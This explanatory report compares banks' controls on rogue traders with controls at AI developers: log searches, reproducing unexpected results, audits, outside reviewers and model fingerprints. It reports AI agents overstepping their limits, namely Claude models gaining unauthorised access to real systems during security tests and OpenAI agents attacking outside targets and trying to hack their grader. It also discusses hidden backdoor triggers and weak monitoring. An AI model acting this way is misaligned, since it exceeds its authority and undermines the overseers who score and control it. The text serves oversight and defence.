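Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

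The gap resembles the one at Macquarie, where a reconciliation left out some trades. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. As far as is known, no dishonest employee was involved, but a gap in the records would also help a dishonest employee.

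Before closing an alert, an investigator should count the available logs and explain any that the search left out. The investigator should then get a record from someone the suspect can't influence, such as the computing supplier or the owner of a system that an agent contacted. If no such record exists, an investigator from another department should reconstruct events from the locked logs. The agent's own explanation deserves no more weight than Jérôme Kerviel's emails did.

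These steps depend on the company monitoring everyone and everything with access. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the report's topics a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

### Explaining sudden success

A bank can estimate what a trading strategy should earn. An AI developer can't predict the research breakthroughs it hopes for, but it can forecast roughly how a model's test scores should improve with more computing power and data. If a team's model scores far above the forecast, another team should try to reproduce the result from the logged data and code, on a smaller scale if a full run would cost too much.

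The team may have had a good idea, but it's also possible that the test answers leaked into the training data, the team used unregistered computing power, or an agent interfered with the scoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets in 2026 and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

The company can hold back any bonus or wider access that depends on a result until someone has reproduced it. Managers racing a competitor will resent the delay, much as bank managers disliked questioning a profitable trader. To lose less time, the company could continue the research during the check but wait to release the model.

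### Internal audit and the board

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett applies the banks' three-part scheme to AI companies. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. In his 2023 paper, he argues that the auditors should report to the board. He also warns that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors recognise bad practice.

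The bank cases support these warnings. Barings' auditors criticised Leeson's double role but advised keeping him, and Allfirst's auditors barely tested Rusnak's options. An AI developer's auditors could test the controls directly by submitting an unauthorised but harmless change to a test model and seeing whether anyone stops it. UBS's board committees never saw the findings that its auditors rated medium risk, so findings about access to model weights should go to an AI developer's board whatever their rating.

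*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical choices, including how often to audit and whether to use employees or outsiders. Outsiders may be more independent, but each one is another person who could leak secrets.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord covers internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House is considering making it binding. A critic whom Mowshowitz cites says that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

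These controls don't help much if the chief executive is the rogue insider and dominates the board. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several parties. A developer could also apply its approval rules to executives, so that nobody can both order a change and approve it.

### What outside reviewers could verify

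In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. The argument included a claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low, which presumably covers an insider who trains a hidden aim into a model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning but could not inspect the logs or test the controls.

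The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and unpublished examples suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is useful evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular control works. The FSA likewise read UBS's 2008 review and was satisfied with the bank's plans.

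Outsiders have since gained more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential details. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

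Amodei compares such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because of METR's staff of about 35, its social ties to AI companies and its free use of their models. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which could remove that weakness. Legal powers would still not guarantee detection, since Daiwa's managers deceived examiners who had extensive legal powers.

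### Missing outside records

Banks can check a trader's story against a counterparty, a cash payment or a market price. An AI developer often has none of these. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and no outside party reports to the company how many copies exist. Research secrets are even harder to track. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. An altered model has no daily price that would reveal the damage, and it may behave normally until someone enters a particular phrase that testers never tried.

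A rogue trader usually has to keep up the deception for months, but an insider who can take a model's weights in 27 minutes may be gone before the first daily reconciliation. AI developers should therefore rely more than banks do on access limits and second approvals, which can prevent the theft. The theory of gambling for resurrection is also less useful here, because a thief or a spy has no loss to win back.

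Outside checks also risk exposing more of a developer's secrets than a bank's. A bank reveals nothing by confirming a trade because the counterparty already knows the terms, but an evaluator who examines a training run may learn things that a rival would pay for. Fingerprints avoid this problem because they reveal almost nothing about the weights. A developer could give an outside auditor the fingerprint of each approved model, and the auditor could later check that the model in use is the same one. This would give the developer an outside record of substitutions, but not of theft.
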